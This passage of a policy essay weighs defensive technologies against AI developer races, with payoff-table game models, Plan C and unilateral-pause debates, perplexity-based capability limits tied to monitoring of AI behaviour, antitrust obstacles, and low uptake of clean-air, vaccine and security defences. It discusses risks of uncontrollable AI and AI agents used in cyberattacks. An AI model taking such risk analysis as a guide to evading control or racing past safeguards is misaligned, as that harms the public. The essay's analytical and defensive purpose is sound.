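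A problem that lacks a technical solution may also lack a political one. Beryl Crowe, replying to Hardin in 1969, argued that this is true of many of the worst problems. Critics of solutionism need to answer his argument, just as engineers need to answer Hardin's. Hardin had assumed that people could agree on what to value, that the state could enforce the agreement, and that its officials would go on protecting the commons. Crowe doubted all three assumptions and described how agencies created in response to public outcry often end up serving the industries they regulate.

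### The best effort and the weakest participant

Hardin's pasture is only one kind of shared problem. The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by how many countries have to help. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), he gives deflecting an asteroid as an example that takes only a single best effort. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* imagines an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years. A single country would have enough reason to pay for the whole mission, so the only real limit would be whether engineers could do it.

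Eradicating a disease, by contrast, depends on the country that does least. The United States was free of polio by 2000, but it has to keep vaccinating because Afghanistan and Pakistan have never stopped the virus from spreading and travellers can carry it anywhere. Barrett calls goods of this kind "weakest links". He distinguishes them from goods that depend on everyone's combined effort, such as slowing climate change, where one country's failure does some damage without ruining the result, and from cases in which states have to agree on what none of them should do.

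One laboratory can design a defensive technology such as a vaccine and publish the recipe for thousands of factories to copy, so only one design effort has to succeed. But if the danger is that some company will build an AI system it cannot control, safety depends on the least careful company, however careful the others are.

### Weinberg's examples, sixty years on

Weinberg called the hydrogen bomb "the nearest thing to a Quick Technological Fix to the problem of war". It made a large war so plainly suicidal that leaders who cared only for their own survival would avoid one, even though people had become no more tolerant. He hoped civil defence would stabilise this fragile peace, but Wiesner and York had already argued that each side's planners would have to treat a large shelter programme on the other side as preparation for a first strike. They also argued that people who took fallout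 shelters seriously would soon want blast shelters, and eventually shelters to live and work in.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the bomb may have worked. But if the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since Weinberg wrote, the world would still have had about a 55 per cent chance of getting through those sixty years without one. The bomb does badly on the measurement rule because we cannot yet tell a sound fix from luck. A single failure could also undo all the years of success.

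His forecast about water is easier to check. He had "little doubt" that within ten to twenty years huge nuclear plants would be desalting seawater on dry coasts around the world. He expected the price to fall eventually below ten cents per thousand gallons, cheap enough for farming. Reactors and desalination both existed, but the plan needed energy far cheaper than any reactor has supplied, and nuclear desalting plants did not spread along those coasts. Many desalination plants operate today, mostly without nuclear power, and cities buy more of their water than farmers do. A technical core is easy to overrate when it works but costs too much.

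Weinberg and Hardin both wrote about population, two years apart. Weinberg thought the most important new technical fix was the intrauterine device, because a woman decides on it once, whereas the pill requires a decision every day. He conceded that it would do less where a man's standing depended on how many children he had. Hardin denied that any technical solution could exist and thought compulsion was needed. Since then the world's fertility rate has fallen from about five children per woman to a little over two. China and, for a time, India used coercion, but most countries did not, so Hardin was mistaken about the need for it. The intrauterine device was only part of the remedy, since contraceptives made smaller families possible, while schooling, higher incomes and the survival of more children gave couples a reason to want them.

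Safer cars are Weinberg's best example, and they also needed a law. Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars in September 1966, three months before his essay appeared in print. American road deaths have since fallen from more than five per hundred million miles driven to fewer than one and a half, though better roads and stricter rules on seat belts and drinking also contributed. Compelling a handful of manufacturers to build safer cars was a much smaller political task than persuading a hundred million drivers to take more care.

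### Ozone and solar power

The effort to protect the ozone layer shows how a technology and a treaty can help each other. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, break down the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, dropped most of the work around 1980, when regulation began to seem unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as governments prepared to negotiate. The Montreal Protocol, agreed in September 1987, at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs over about a decade. Six months later DuPont announced that it would stop making them, and by 1992 the parties had agreed that rich countries would end production by 1996.

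CFC substitutes were like the stall that earns 50 in the example of Hardin's pasture. They cost more than CFCs in many uses, so firms would not have switched quickly on their own, but they made a ban cheap enough to accept. The prospect of a ban in turn gave DuPont a market for the substitutes. The treaty also gave reluctant countries reasons to join. It barred members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, and a fund paid poorer members' extra costs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Scientists advising the parties expect ozone to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

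The remedy created a new problem, as Weinberg had warned fixes tend to do. Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the parties amended the treaty to cut those as well.

Solar power took longer, and governments subsidised it before it could pay for itself. In the mid-1970s a solar module cost about $100 per watt in today's money, and by 2019 it cost less than 40 cents. The price fell by roughly a fifth each time the world's total installed capacity doubled, so every buyer had a reason to wait for others to buy first, which is itself a coordination problem. Japan subsidised rooftop panels from 1994, and a German law of 2000 guaranteed owners a high price for their electricity for twenty years. German households paid for much of this through their bills. Chinese manufacturers, with help from their government, built factories to meet the demand, and German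 customers thus helped to lower the price that people in India or Texas now pay for panels.

Cheap solar panels then changed the politics. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* sets out the argument for putting technology first. Traditional climate talks are a quarrel over how to share a burden, but if clean energy costs less than fossil fuel, there will be "no burden to be shared". This has largely come true for new electricity in sunny places, where governments can now promise cleaner power without asking voters to pay more. It is much less true for steel, aviation, farming or the owners of existing coal plants. Global fossil fuel emissions were still at a record high in 2024.

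### A checklist for defensive technologies

These arguments and cases can be turned into five questions to ask of any d/acc proposal.

1. Does the tool act on the cause of the harm, or on a step that the harm cannot avoid even if someone is trying to get round it?
2. Could people who distrust each other agree on whether it had worked?
3. Does a version exist that already works, at something like the right price?
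4. Do the people who must build, buy or install it have their own reason to do so? If they do not, who will pay them or compel them?
5. Does success depend on one good effort, on everyone's combined effort or on the least willing participant?

A poor answer to the question about causes nearly rules out a technical fix. A project with poor answers on measurement or a working version is still research and should not yet count as protection. A subsidy or a law can often make up for a poor answer about people's reasons to adopt the tool, as with solar panels and safer cars. If success depends on the least willing participant, the tool also needs an agreement.

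Cleaning indoor air meets most of the conditions for a successful technical fix. An airborne virus has to travel through air to reach the next person, and a filter can catch it on the way. Engineers have made good filters for decades. The particles left in a room are easy to count, although the infections prevented are harder to count because people also catch diseases elsewhere. Success depends on the combined effort of many building owners, so one owner who refuses to install filters cannot undo it. Suppose each patient passes a virus to 1.5 others on average, always indoors, and filters cut transmission by 60 per cent wherever they are installed. With filters in half of all indoor space, each patient infects 1.05 others and the outbreak still grows slowly. With filters in 60 per cent of it, the figure is 0.96 and the outbreak dies out. Filters at that level would not stop a much more contagious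 virus such as measles, and an attacker might choose a germ that spreads some other way. The weakest point is motive. Clean air is a public good, so owners may not install enough filters on their own, and a city would probably need a subsidy or a building rule.

Brain-computer interfaces, which Buterin suggested as a way for people to keep up with superintelligent AI, do not meet Sarewitz and Nelson's standard. The danger is that some company or state will build a system nobody can control, and giving other people better minds does not stop it. There is no agreed way to measure whether a person joined to a far more capable machine is still in charge. Surgeons have implanted devices that let paralysed patients move a cursor or produce speech, but this work provides a proven technical base only for restoring lost abilities, not for improving thought. Developers also have an incentive to leave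 humans out. Buterin warned in 2023 that, in a competitive world, societies that let machines take over would outperform those that insisted on human control, and a company that removes the slower human gains in the same way. Safety would then depend on the least patient developer. By Sarewitz and Nelson's standard, a funder could still reasonably pay for the interfaces as long-term research, but should not count on them against systems that may arrive within a few years.

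## Can defensive technology stop a race between AI developers?

A race between AI developers is the clearest coordination problem among the dangers of AI. Each company may want the whole industry to slow down but still hurry because it expects its rivals to. Buterin wants tools that make the world safer, but whether they would slow the race depends on how they change the companies' incentives. A small game with invented numbers is the easiest way to see this.

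### Two developers and a prize

Suppose two frontier developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. They compete for a prize worth 10, which covers profit, influence and anything else a leader gains. If both make the same choice, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Racing also risks harm to both, so each one that races subtracts h from both payoffs, where h is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

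| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2 − h, B gets 8 − h |
| A races | A gets 8 − h, B gets 2 − h | A gets 5 − 2h, B gets 5 − 2h |

When h = 2, if B restrains, A gets 5 by restraining and 6 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 5 if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Hardin's herdsmen faced a version of it with more players.

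With h = 4, A gets 4 from racing and 5 from restraint if its rival restrains, and −3 from racing and −2 from restraint if its rival races. Restraint is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for its rival, so both restrain and each gets 5. Racing adds 3 to a developer's share of the prize, from 5 to 8 if its rival restrains or from 2 to 5 if its rival races, but lowers its payoff by h. A developer therefore races whenever h is below 3.

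Suppose engineers build a defence that cuts h from 4 to 2. The developers no longer fear the harm enough to hold back, so both race, and each gets 1 instead of 5. If h was already 2 and the defence cuts it to 1, the developers keep racing and each gets 3 instead of 1. But racing now beats restraint by 2 instead of 1, so a slowdown would be harder to negotiate later. Only a defence that removed the harm completely would let the developers race and still get 5 each.

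A defence that only absorbs harm does not give AI developers a more profitable alternative to racing. Cow stalls, by contrast, can save the shared pasture in Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" because they give each herdsman something more profitable to do than overgraze.

### When protection speeds things up

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has worked at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a similar argument about technical safety research in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024). He rejects the idea that some technical work helps humanity however people apply it. Companies delay releasing products partly because the products misbehave, so a researcher who fixes the misbehaviour lets the company release sooner and leaves everyone else less time to prepare. On this view, judging a piece of safety research requires asking who will use it and what they would have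 done without it.

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about misaligned AI, developed the method from 2017 as a step towards systems that do what people want. OpenAI later used it to turn a raw text predictor into ChatGPT, whose success set off a rush of investment and rival chatbots. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, argued in 2023 that the method had sped up AI development only modestly, partly because others would soon have done the same. This can't be tested directly. Either way, OpenAI had been waiting for a product that worked, not holding back for fear of catastrophe, so the episode supports Critch's claim about speed better than it supports the jump from restraint to racing in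 the game.

In the 1960s, missile defence, like large shelter programmes, threatened to weaken the fear of retaliation that kept the United States and the Soviet Union from war. A country might be tempted to strike first if it could shoot down the missiles its enemy had left to fire back. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. McNamara later recalled Kosygin replying that defence was moral and attack immoral.

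Kosygin's instinct is close to the one behind d/acc, but events did not support it. When the Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, American planners responded with missiles that each carried several warheads, which could overwhelm the interceptors for less money than the Soviet Union would need to add more. The planners had other reasons for wanting the extra warheads, but the Moscow system gave them one of their best arguments, and the Soviet Union then built multiple-warhead missiles of its own. Wiesner and York had predicted this kind of response in 1964. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which left nearly all their people undefended because both governments thought this was safer. It allowed each country two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site.

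The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, saying it needed protection from smaller states with a few missiles. Russia at once abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons designed to get past American defences and blamed the withdrawal for them. Yet both countries kept shrinking their arsenals for years after 2002. The strategists who opposed missile defence were right that the other side would react, but the reaction to a small system was much smaller than many of them had feared.

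Missile defence also differs from d/acc because interceptors around Moscow protect Moscow, whereas Buterin wants defences that anyone can copy. President Reagan offered to give the Soviet Union the missile shield that his Strategic Defense Initiative was meant to produce, but at Reykjavik in 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev told him that he could not take the offer seriously from a country that would not share even milking machines. The Soviet Union would have had to trust the United States to share the shield later. A vaccine recipe that its designers have already published does not require that trust, so Buterin's insistence on open designs removes much of what made missile defence alarming. Open designs do not answer Critch, however, since a vaccine that everybody has would still make racing less frightening for a developer.

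### Making a lead worth less

D/acc's best reply draws on the theory of the security dilemma, which the American political scientist Robert Jervis set out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state that arms to protect itself often makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm in turn, and all of them can end up in more danger although none wanted a fight. Jervis argued that the severity of this problem depends on whether defence has the advantage and whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. He tested the first condition by asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Where defence is cheap and looks different from attack, each state can protect itself without frightening the rest.

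In Jervis's account, defence eases tensions because it reduces what an aggressor can hope to win. In the game, defence can likewise reduce the prize. If the most powerful AI would let its owner break into rivals' computers or coerce its neighbours, then secure computers and locally controlled defences reduce the reward for building it first. Buterin's latest version of d/acc has this aim. According to EconoTimes, he wants to spread defensive AI tools so that no organisation holds a decisive advantage.

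Suppose such defences change the split from 8 and 2 to 6 and 4, with h still at 2. If its rival holds back, a developer now gets 4 by racing and 5 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 2 by holding back. Both developers do better by holding back, so each gets 5. Racing adds only 1 to a developer's share but causes it a harm of 2. A defence can therefore end a race by pushing the gain from a lead below the harm that remains. A defence that lowers both the gain and the harm can also preserve restraint. If h is 4 under the original split, both developers hold back, and they still do after a new technology cuts h to 2 and changes the split to 6 and 4.

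Not every d/acc technology reduces the reward for winning the race. Secure software does, because it makes a lead in hacking less useful. Vaccines and air filters mainly reduce harm, since companies do not race in order to spread disease. Much of what a leading AI company wins is customers, and secure software does not make customers less valuable. Openly released models might, because a company cannot charge much for being slightly ahead if anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best one. EconoTimes reports Buterin's argument that public model weights could reduce the advantage of closed laboratories. But nobody can recall weights after release, and users can strip out the safeguards. Developers would then face a danger from outsiders that their own restraint could not remove.

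Jervis's other condition, that defence can be told apart from offence, is harder to meet. An air filter is clearly not a weapon, but an AI system that finds software flaws so that owners can repair them will also find flaws for attackers. The best such system is also likely to come from the same training run that rivals fear, so from outside, a company rushing to build cyber defences looks the same as one rushing to gain a lead in AI. The defences that look least like weapons also do the least to reduce the value of a lead, so d/acc falls short of Jervis's most favourable case.

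A penalty can also make restraint the better choice, without changing the prize. If the original split and h = 2 still hold, and any developer detected racing loses 3, then certain detection leads both to restrain. Racing brings 3 against a developer that restrains, while restraint brings 5, and it brings −2 against a racer, while restraint brings 0. Without the penalty, racing was worth only 1 more than restraint, so any chance above one in three of losing 3 is enough to deter it. If a defence has cut h to 1, racing is worth 2 more than restraint, and the chance of detection has to exceed two in three. Defences that only absorb harm therefore make an agreement harder to enforce.

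### Harm that developers neither bear nor believe in

The game's most important simplification is that each developer suffers the harm in full and estimates it correctly. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would own no part of the company that caused it, and the people who run the company may think it very unlikely. Suppose that each racer causes a harm of 4 but the developers count only a quarter of it. They race, because the gain of 3 from racing exceeds the harm of 1 that they count, and each ends up with −3. A defence that cuts the true harm to 2 then doesn't change their behaviour, since they were already racing, and it raises each developer's result from −3 to 1.

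The worry that protection encourages racing applies to developers who were holding back out of fear. If developers were going to race anyway, a defence makes things better, although it does not stop them.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the leading companies are somewhat afraid but are racing anyway. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", partly because AI had begun to help build its own successors. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) replied that the companies had since released models that beat their earlier records, and advised readers to ignore what laboratories say about risk. However, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that their company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost",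 according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). By early December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*).

In the game, a developer that sincerely puts the harm at 2 will say that everyone ought to slow down, and it will race until everyone does. Such a company can be expected to issue warnings and still make new releases, so sceptics cannot conclude from the releases alone that the warnings are insincere.

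The game also adds the harms from each racer together, which may be wrong. Suppose the danger comes from whoever first builds a system nobody can control, so that one racer causes a harm of 4 to both developers and a second racer adds nothing. If the rival holds back, a developer still gets 5 by holding back too, but only 4 by racing. If the rival races, holding back brings −2 and racing brings 1. Each developer should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. Jervis illustrated such situations with Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, though each may run off after a hare if he doubts the others. A shield matters less here than each developer's confidence that the other will hold back, and people concerned with AI safety spent much of the autumn arguing over how much confidence the leading companies deserve.

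### Plan C and Buterin's answer

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, sorted the strategies into two groups. Plan A is to work for a worldwide pause, hopefully lasting decades, during which researchers could learn how to make AI pursue what its makers intend. If Plan A fails, Plan C is for the leading companies that take misaligned AI seriously to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. They would "burn the lead" on safety research, using systems just short of superintelligence, and release the result at the last moment before a less careful rival caught up. Alexander called the plan dangerous but found it hard to think of a better one for that situation.

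Alexander objects to employees resigning in protest because Plan C needs the careful companies to have good safety teams and as large a lead as possible, and resignations could deprive them of both. He assumes that somebody will race whatever the careful companies do, so their restraint would prevent nothing and would give the lead to someone worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagreed with much of the essay but accepted that Alexander is probably right about the odds. A worldwide pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, so a large share of the futures that go well may depend on something like Plan C. Mowshowitz thought that moderate calls to stop would probably help Plan C as well.

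In his essay of 28 November, Buterin compared Plan C with an openly domineering argument for American supremacy in AI. He found the tone of Alexander's version much wiser but the substance "basically the exact same thing". The reasoning in both is that powerful AI is dangerous and our side is the good one, so our side should build it first. Buterin suspects that in most conflicts both parties have good reason to think they are right, and that a party that shows its opponent no mercy in such a conflict may ruin both.

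EconoTimes reports that if several laboratories adopt the plan, he expects each to treat its rivals' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. The pressure to stay ahead would then reward secrecy and an ever narrower circle of trusted partners. The newspaper's summary also has the leader pushing for a worldwide halt, which is not part of Alexander's definition of Plan C, but the argument about several laboratories does not depend on that detail. The game shows that developers can end up in such a race without any dishonesty, simply by overrating their own care. Suppose each racer actually causes a harm of 4, which ought to make both developers hold back, but each believes that its own racing causes a harm of only 1, because it is careful, and that its rival's causes 4. Each then expects to gain 3 in share by racing and lose only 1 from the harm it causes, so both race, and both end up with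 −3.

Alexander replies, in a passage Pace quotes, that nobody asks the weaker evil to surrender first. He would not want a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs, or good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace answers with a group of Mexican citizens who arm themselves to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, and who promise to restore democracy afterwards. Even a government that had defeated the cartels would arrest them. In Alexander's examples the second armed party limits the damage the first can do, but Pace's armed citizens are a new danger. Which comparison fits AI depends largely on a technical question. A careful company's lead is worth having if a few months of extra work can make a superintelligent system safe. Otherwise, its system is about as dangerous as anyone else's.

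Plan C also needs a lead that lasts. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) interprets Anthropic's conduct as a version of this plan, in which the company races to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then stops to do safety research. CA23 expects its lead at that point to be under a month. Alexander allows for several companies holding a joint lead, which could be longer, but they would have to agree to stop together just when each had the most to gain by continuing.

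Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that one leading company announce that it has stopped capability research, on terms it sets itself. The company would move staff to safety and products instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if nobody followed. Irving thinks this may be no harder to obtain than a promise to pause if others do, because keeping that promise would require acting on ambiguous evidence about rivals, and companies seldom do that.

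With h = 2 and the original split, a developer that stops alone for one period gets 0 instead of 1. If the rival then stops too, each gains 4 in every period that follows. Even if the truce lasted only one period, stopping first would be worthwhile if the chance of the rival joining were better than one in four. In practice the developer would also lose ground that it could not easily recover, so its loss would be larger. Defences of the kind Buterin wants would reduce that loss. With a split of 6 and 4, a developer that stops while its rival races does better than one that races too.

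Buterin and Alexander thus differ on how useful a lead should be. Plan C works best if careful companies have a long lead and can do a great deal with it, while d/acc works best if nobody can do much with a lead.

### Limits that the developers propose

In November 2026 OpenAI offered the beginnings of an agreement when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common yardstick for models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that progress in AI comes mostly from training better predictors of text, so developers should compare perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. He published OpenAI's own figures, although competitors could see from them where the company stood. The Rupture Brief gives some of these figures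 as losses, where loss is the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76.

Altman and Brockman followed on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. Under Pachocki's scheme, the laboratories would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. The agreement would hold the laboratories back, and the monitoring technology would be a condition for going further.

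*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. It also quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR, who doubted that perplexity was exactly right but thought it much better than counting computing power, because much recent progress has come from using the same computers more efficiently.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and two objections. Each laboratory measures perplexity on its own private code, so nobody can compare the scores. More importantly, perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards it for successful answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity), yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan argued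 that if developers capped only the early stage, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

The same problem arose in nuclear arms control. In 1972, alongside the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers each had. The freeze did not cover warheads, so both sides put more on each missile, and the number of warheads rose through the 1970s. A limit on one ingredient moves the race to another unless negotiators can limit both. Kaplan's post also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, which neither OpenAI essay proposes.

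Publishing scores before there is an agreement is itself risky. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. In the model, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's progress, because teams that discover they are nearly level have the most reason to give up safety. Pachocki's openness is a necessary step if an agreement follows, but it could lead teams to take more risks if none does.

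Competition law makes such an agreement harder to reach. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Speeches are weak evidence of a conspiracy, but a signed limit on how fast each company improves its product would give plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

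Good intentions may not protect an agreement between AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the American Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that competitors may not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Judges have been more tolerant of joint technical standards, and a shared safety test might qualify as one more easily than an agreement to limit the pace of development.

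In the game with h = 4, two restrained developers get 5 each and a lone racer gets 4, so an expected legal bill of more than 1 for agreeing to hold back would tempt a developer to race when it would otherwise have held back. The law punishes agreements but leaves a single company free to slow down by itself, so Irving's pause is legally safer than the joint pause in Plan C.

Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A limit that Congress imposed on every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law have not conspired, but a rival in another country would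 be free to ignore the limit.

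## Why do working defences go unused?

A defence can change the odds in a race between AI developers, or reduce the harm from a disaster, only if people use it. Someone has to pay for an air filter or a security patch and install it, and often people have to change their habits. Biology and computer security are the fields where d/acc has the most technology ready, but much of it goes unused.

### An eighteenfold cut, on paper

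In his response to *AI 2027*, Buterin estimated how much a few defences combined could slow an airborne disease. Cleaner air, from ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light, would cut transmission fourfold. Tests that gave people results within hours would cut it threefold, because infected people would stay away from others. Even a crude boost to the airways' immune defences would cut it by a further factor of 1.5. He put the combined effect at "perhaps 10-20x" and thought it would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

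Multiplying his figures gives 18. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, and dividing that range by 18 gives 0.7 to 1.0 new infections per case. An outbreak shrinks when that number is below one, so the claim holds, though with no margin at the top of the range.

These measures contain measles only if nearly everyone takes part. Without quarantine, the remaining measures cut transmission sixfold, and each case still infects two or three people. If people do quarantine but cleaner air covers only half of the contacts in which they could infect each other, half of the transmission continues in full and the other half falls to a quarter. That leaves 62.5 per cent of the original transmission, so the fourfold cut becomes a 1.6-fold cut and measles spreads again. In Buterin's 2042 story, 60 per cent of people follow the advice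 to mask and stay at home. If only 60 per cent of infected people quarantined, the threefold cut from quarantine would shrink to about 1.7-fold.

| What people do | Combined cut in transmission | New infections per measles case |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes part | 18 times | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| 60 per cent of infected people quarantine | 10 times | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Cleaner air covers half of contacts | 7.2 times | 1.7 to 2.5 |
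| Nobody quarantines | 6 times | 2 to 3 |
| 60 per cent quarantine and cleaner air covers half of contacts | 4 times | 3 to 4.5 |

Even with perfect quarantine, cleaner air would have to cover more than five-sixths of contacts to stop measles at the low end of its range of infectiousness. But measles is the hardest case. Each person with the original strain of Covid-19 infected about three others, so the fourfold cut in the bottom row would reduce that to about 0.75 and end the outbreak.

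Buterin granted that some of these measures might be "technically feasible but unrealistic to deploy" on a short timeline. He replied that in the scenario he was criticising, an AI covers fields with factories by 2030, so the world's second-strongest AI could fit lamps and filters in buildings by then. That would supply the labour, but somebody would still have to order the work and pay for it.

### Lamps in classrooms and care homes

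A fourfold cut in infection from cleaner air is plausible. In the late 1930s William and Mildred Wells, who studied airborne infection at the University of Pennsylvania, put ultraviolet lamps in the upper part of classrooms in schools near Philadelphia. When measles arrived in 1941, about 13 per cent of the susceptible children in the classrooms with lamps caught it, against about 54 per cent in the others. Other researchers then tried lamps in rural schools in New York State, but measles still spread among the pupils. The usual explanation is that the children rode to school together in buses that had no lamps.

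Conventional germicidal lamps can hurt eyes and skin, so installers point them above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light, at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, barely gets through the dead outer layer of the skin, so these lamps can shine directly on people. Eadie and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, 2022) released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber and found that five such lamps removed 98 per cent of them from the air. Matching that with ventilation would have taken 184 air changes an hour, while hospital wards typically aim for about six. Researchers at Columbia University later hung far-ultraviolet lamps in a room where staff clean mouse cages and measured 99.8 per cent less infectious mouse norovirus in the air. The lamps make a little ozone, so rooms still need ventilation.

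Those experiments counted microbes, and the results are much weaker when researchers count sick people. In South Australia, a team fitted older-style germicidal lamps in the shared areas of four care homes and alternated periods with the lamps on and off for about two years. Respiratory infections were about 9 per cent lower with the lamps on, a difference that chance could easily explain. In New South Wales, another team put air purifiers in the bedrooms of 135 care-home residents, with a working filter for one period and no filter for another. Infections fell by more than in the lamp trial, but the reduction was statistically significant only among the 104 residents who finished the study, and narrowly missed significance among all 135. Care-home residents eat together, receive visitors and need staff to lean over them, so a device in one part of the building doesn't protect them during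 many of their contacts.

Studies without random assignment have found larger effects. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared 169 elementary schools in Georgia in late 2020 and found 39 per cent fewer Covid-19 cases per pupil in those that had improved ventilation, and 48 per cent fewer in those that had also added filtration. But only about one school in nine answered the survey, and those that improved their ventilation may have been more careful in other ways. In the Marche region of Italy, a study of more than 10,000 classrooms found infections at least 74 per cent lower in the 316 with mechanical ventilation, which is close to Buterin's fourfold cut. His figure is therefore plausible for a well-equipped room, but nobody has shown a cut of that size across a town.

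### A vaccine that people stop taking

Vaccination met every criterion Sarewitz and Nelson set for a technical fix, yet it can still fail if too few people take it. Two doses of the measles vaccine still protect about 97 per cent of those who receive them. But coverage among American kindergarten pupils fell from 95.2 per cent in the school year before the pandemic to 92.5 per cent in 2024–25, and the country recorded more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most in over thirty years. The great majority of the patients were unvaccinated or did not know whether they had been vaccinated.

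A few percentage points of vaccination coverage can determine whether a measles outbreak grows. At 92.5 per cent coverage, about one person in ten remains susceptible, so each case infects 1.2 to 1.9 others. Cleaner air in half of contacts would reduce that to between 0.8 and 1.2, though it would fall far short of stopping measles by itself. A partly installed defence can therefore be worth having if another defence already prevents most transmission. This is the best argument for Buterin's practice of combining defences.

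Gentle encouragement raises uptake only a little. In 2020, Milkman and colleagues tested 19 versions of a text message on 47,306 American patients before doctors' appointments. On average the messages raised flu vaccination by about two percentage points, and the best by less than five. Requirements raise uptake more. California stopped accepting parents' personal beliefs as a reason to skip school vaccines in 2016, and the share of kindergarten pupils with every required dose rose from 90.4 per cent in 2014–15 to 95.6 per cent in 2016–17. Some parents then found doctors willing to write medical exemptions, so the state tightened the law again in 2019. First vaccinations jumped when France and Italy announced in 2021 that people would need a Covid pass for cafés, trains or work, and Karaivanov and colleagues estimated that this eventually raised uptake by about eight percentage points in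 France and twelve in Italy.

Buterin dislikes this method. In his January 2025 essay, he blamed vaccine mandates and compulsory distancing for a political backlash that "may reverberate for decades". American school vaccination rates fell after the Covid mandates, as his view would predict, but they also fell after long school closures and widespread false claims about vaccines, and nobody has cleanly separated these causes. Clean air has an advantage here because it protects people without requiring them to accept a treatment or change their behaviour.

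### Forgotten keys and unrepaired flaws

Computer security has the same gap, and it is better documented there. In November 2026 staff of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post on attacks by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that NCSC staff had seen such attacks increase since September. The attackers ran software that security testers had written to probe their clients' systems, using cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, but an agent could find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC judged that good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

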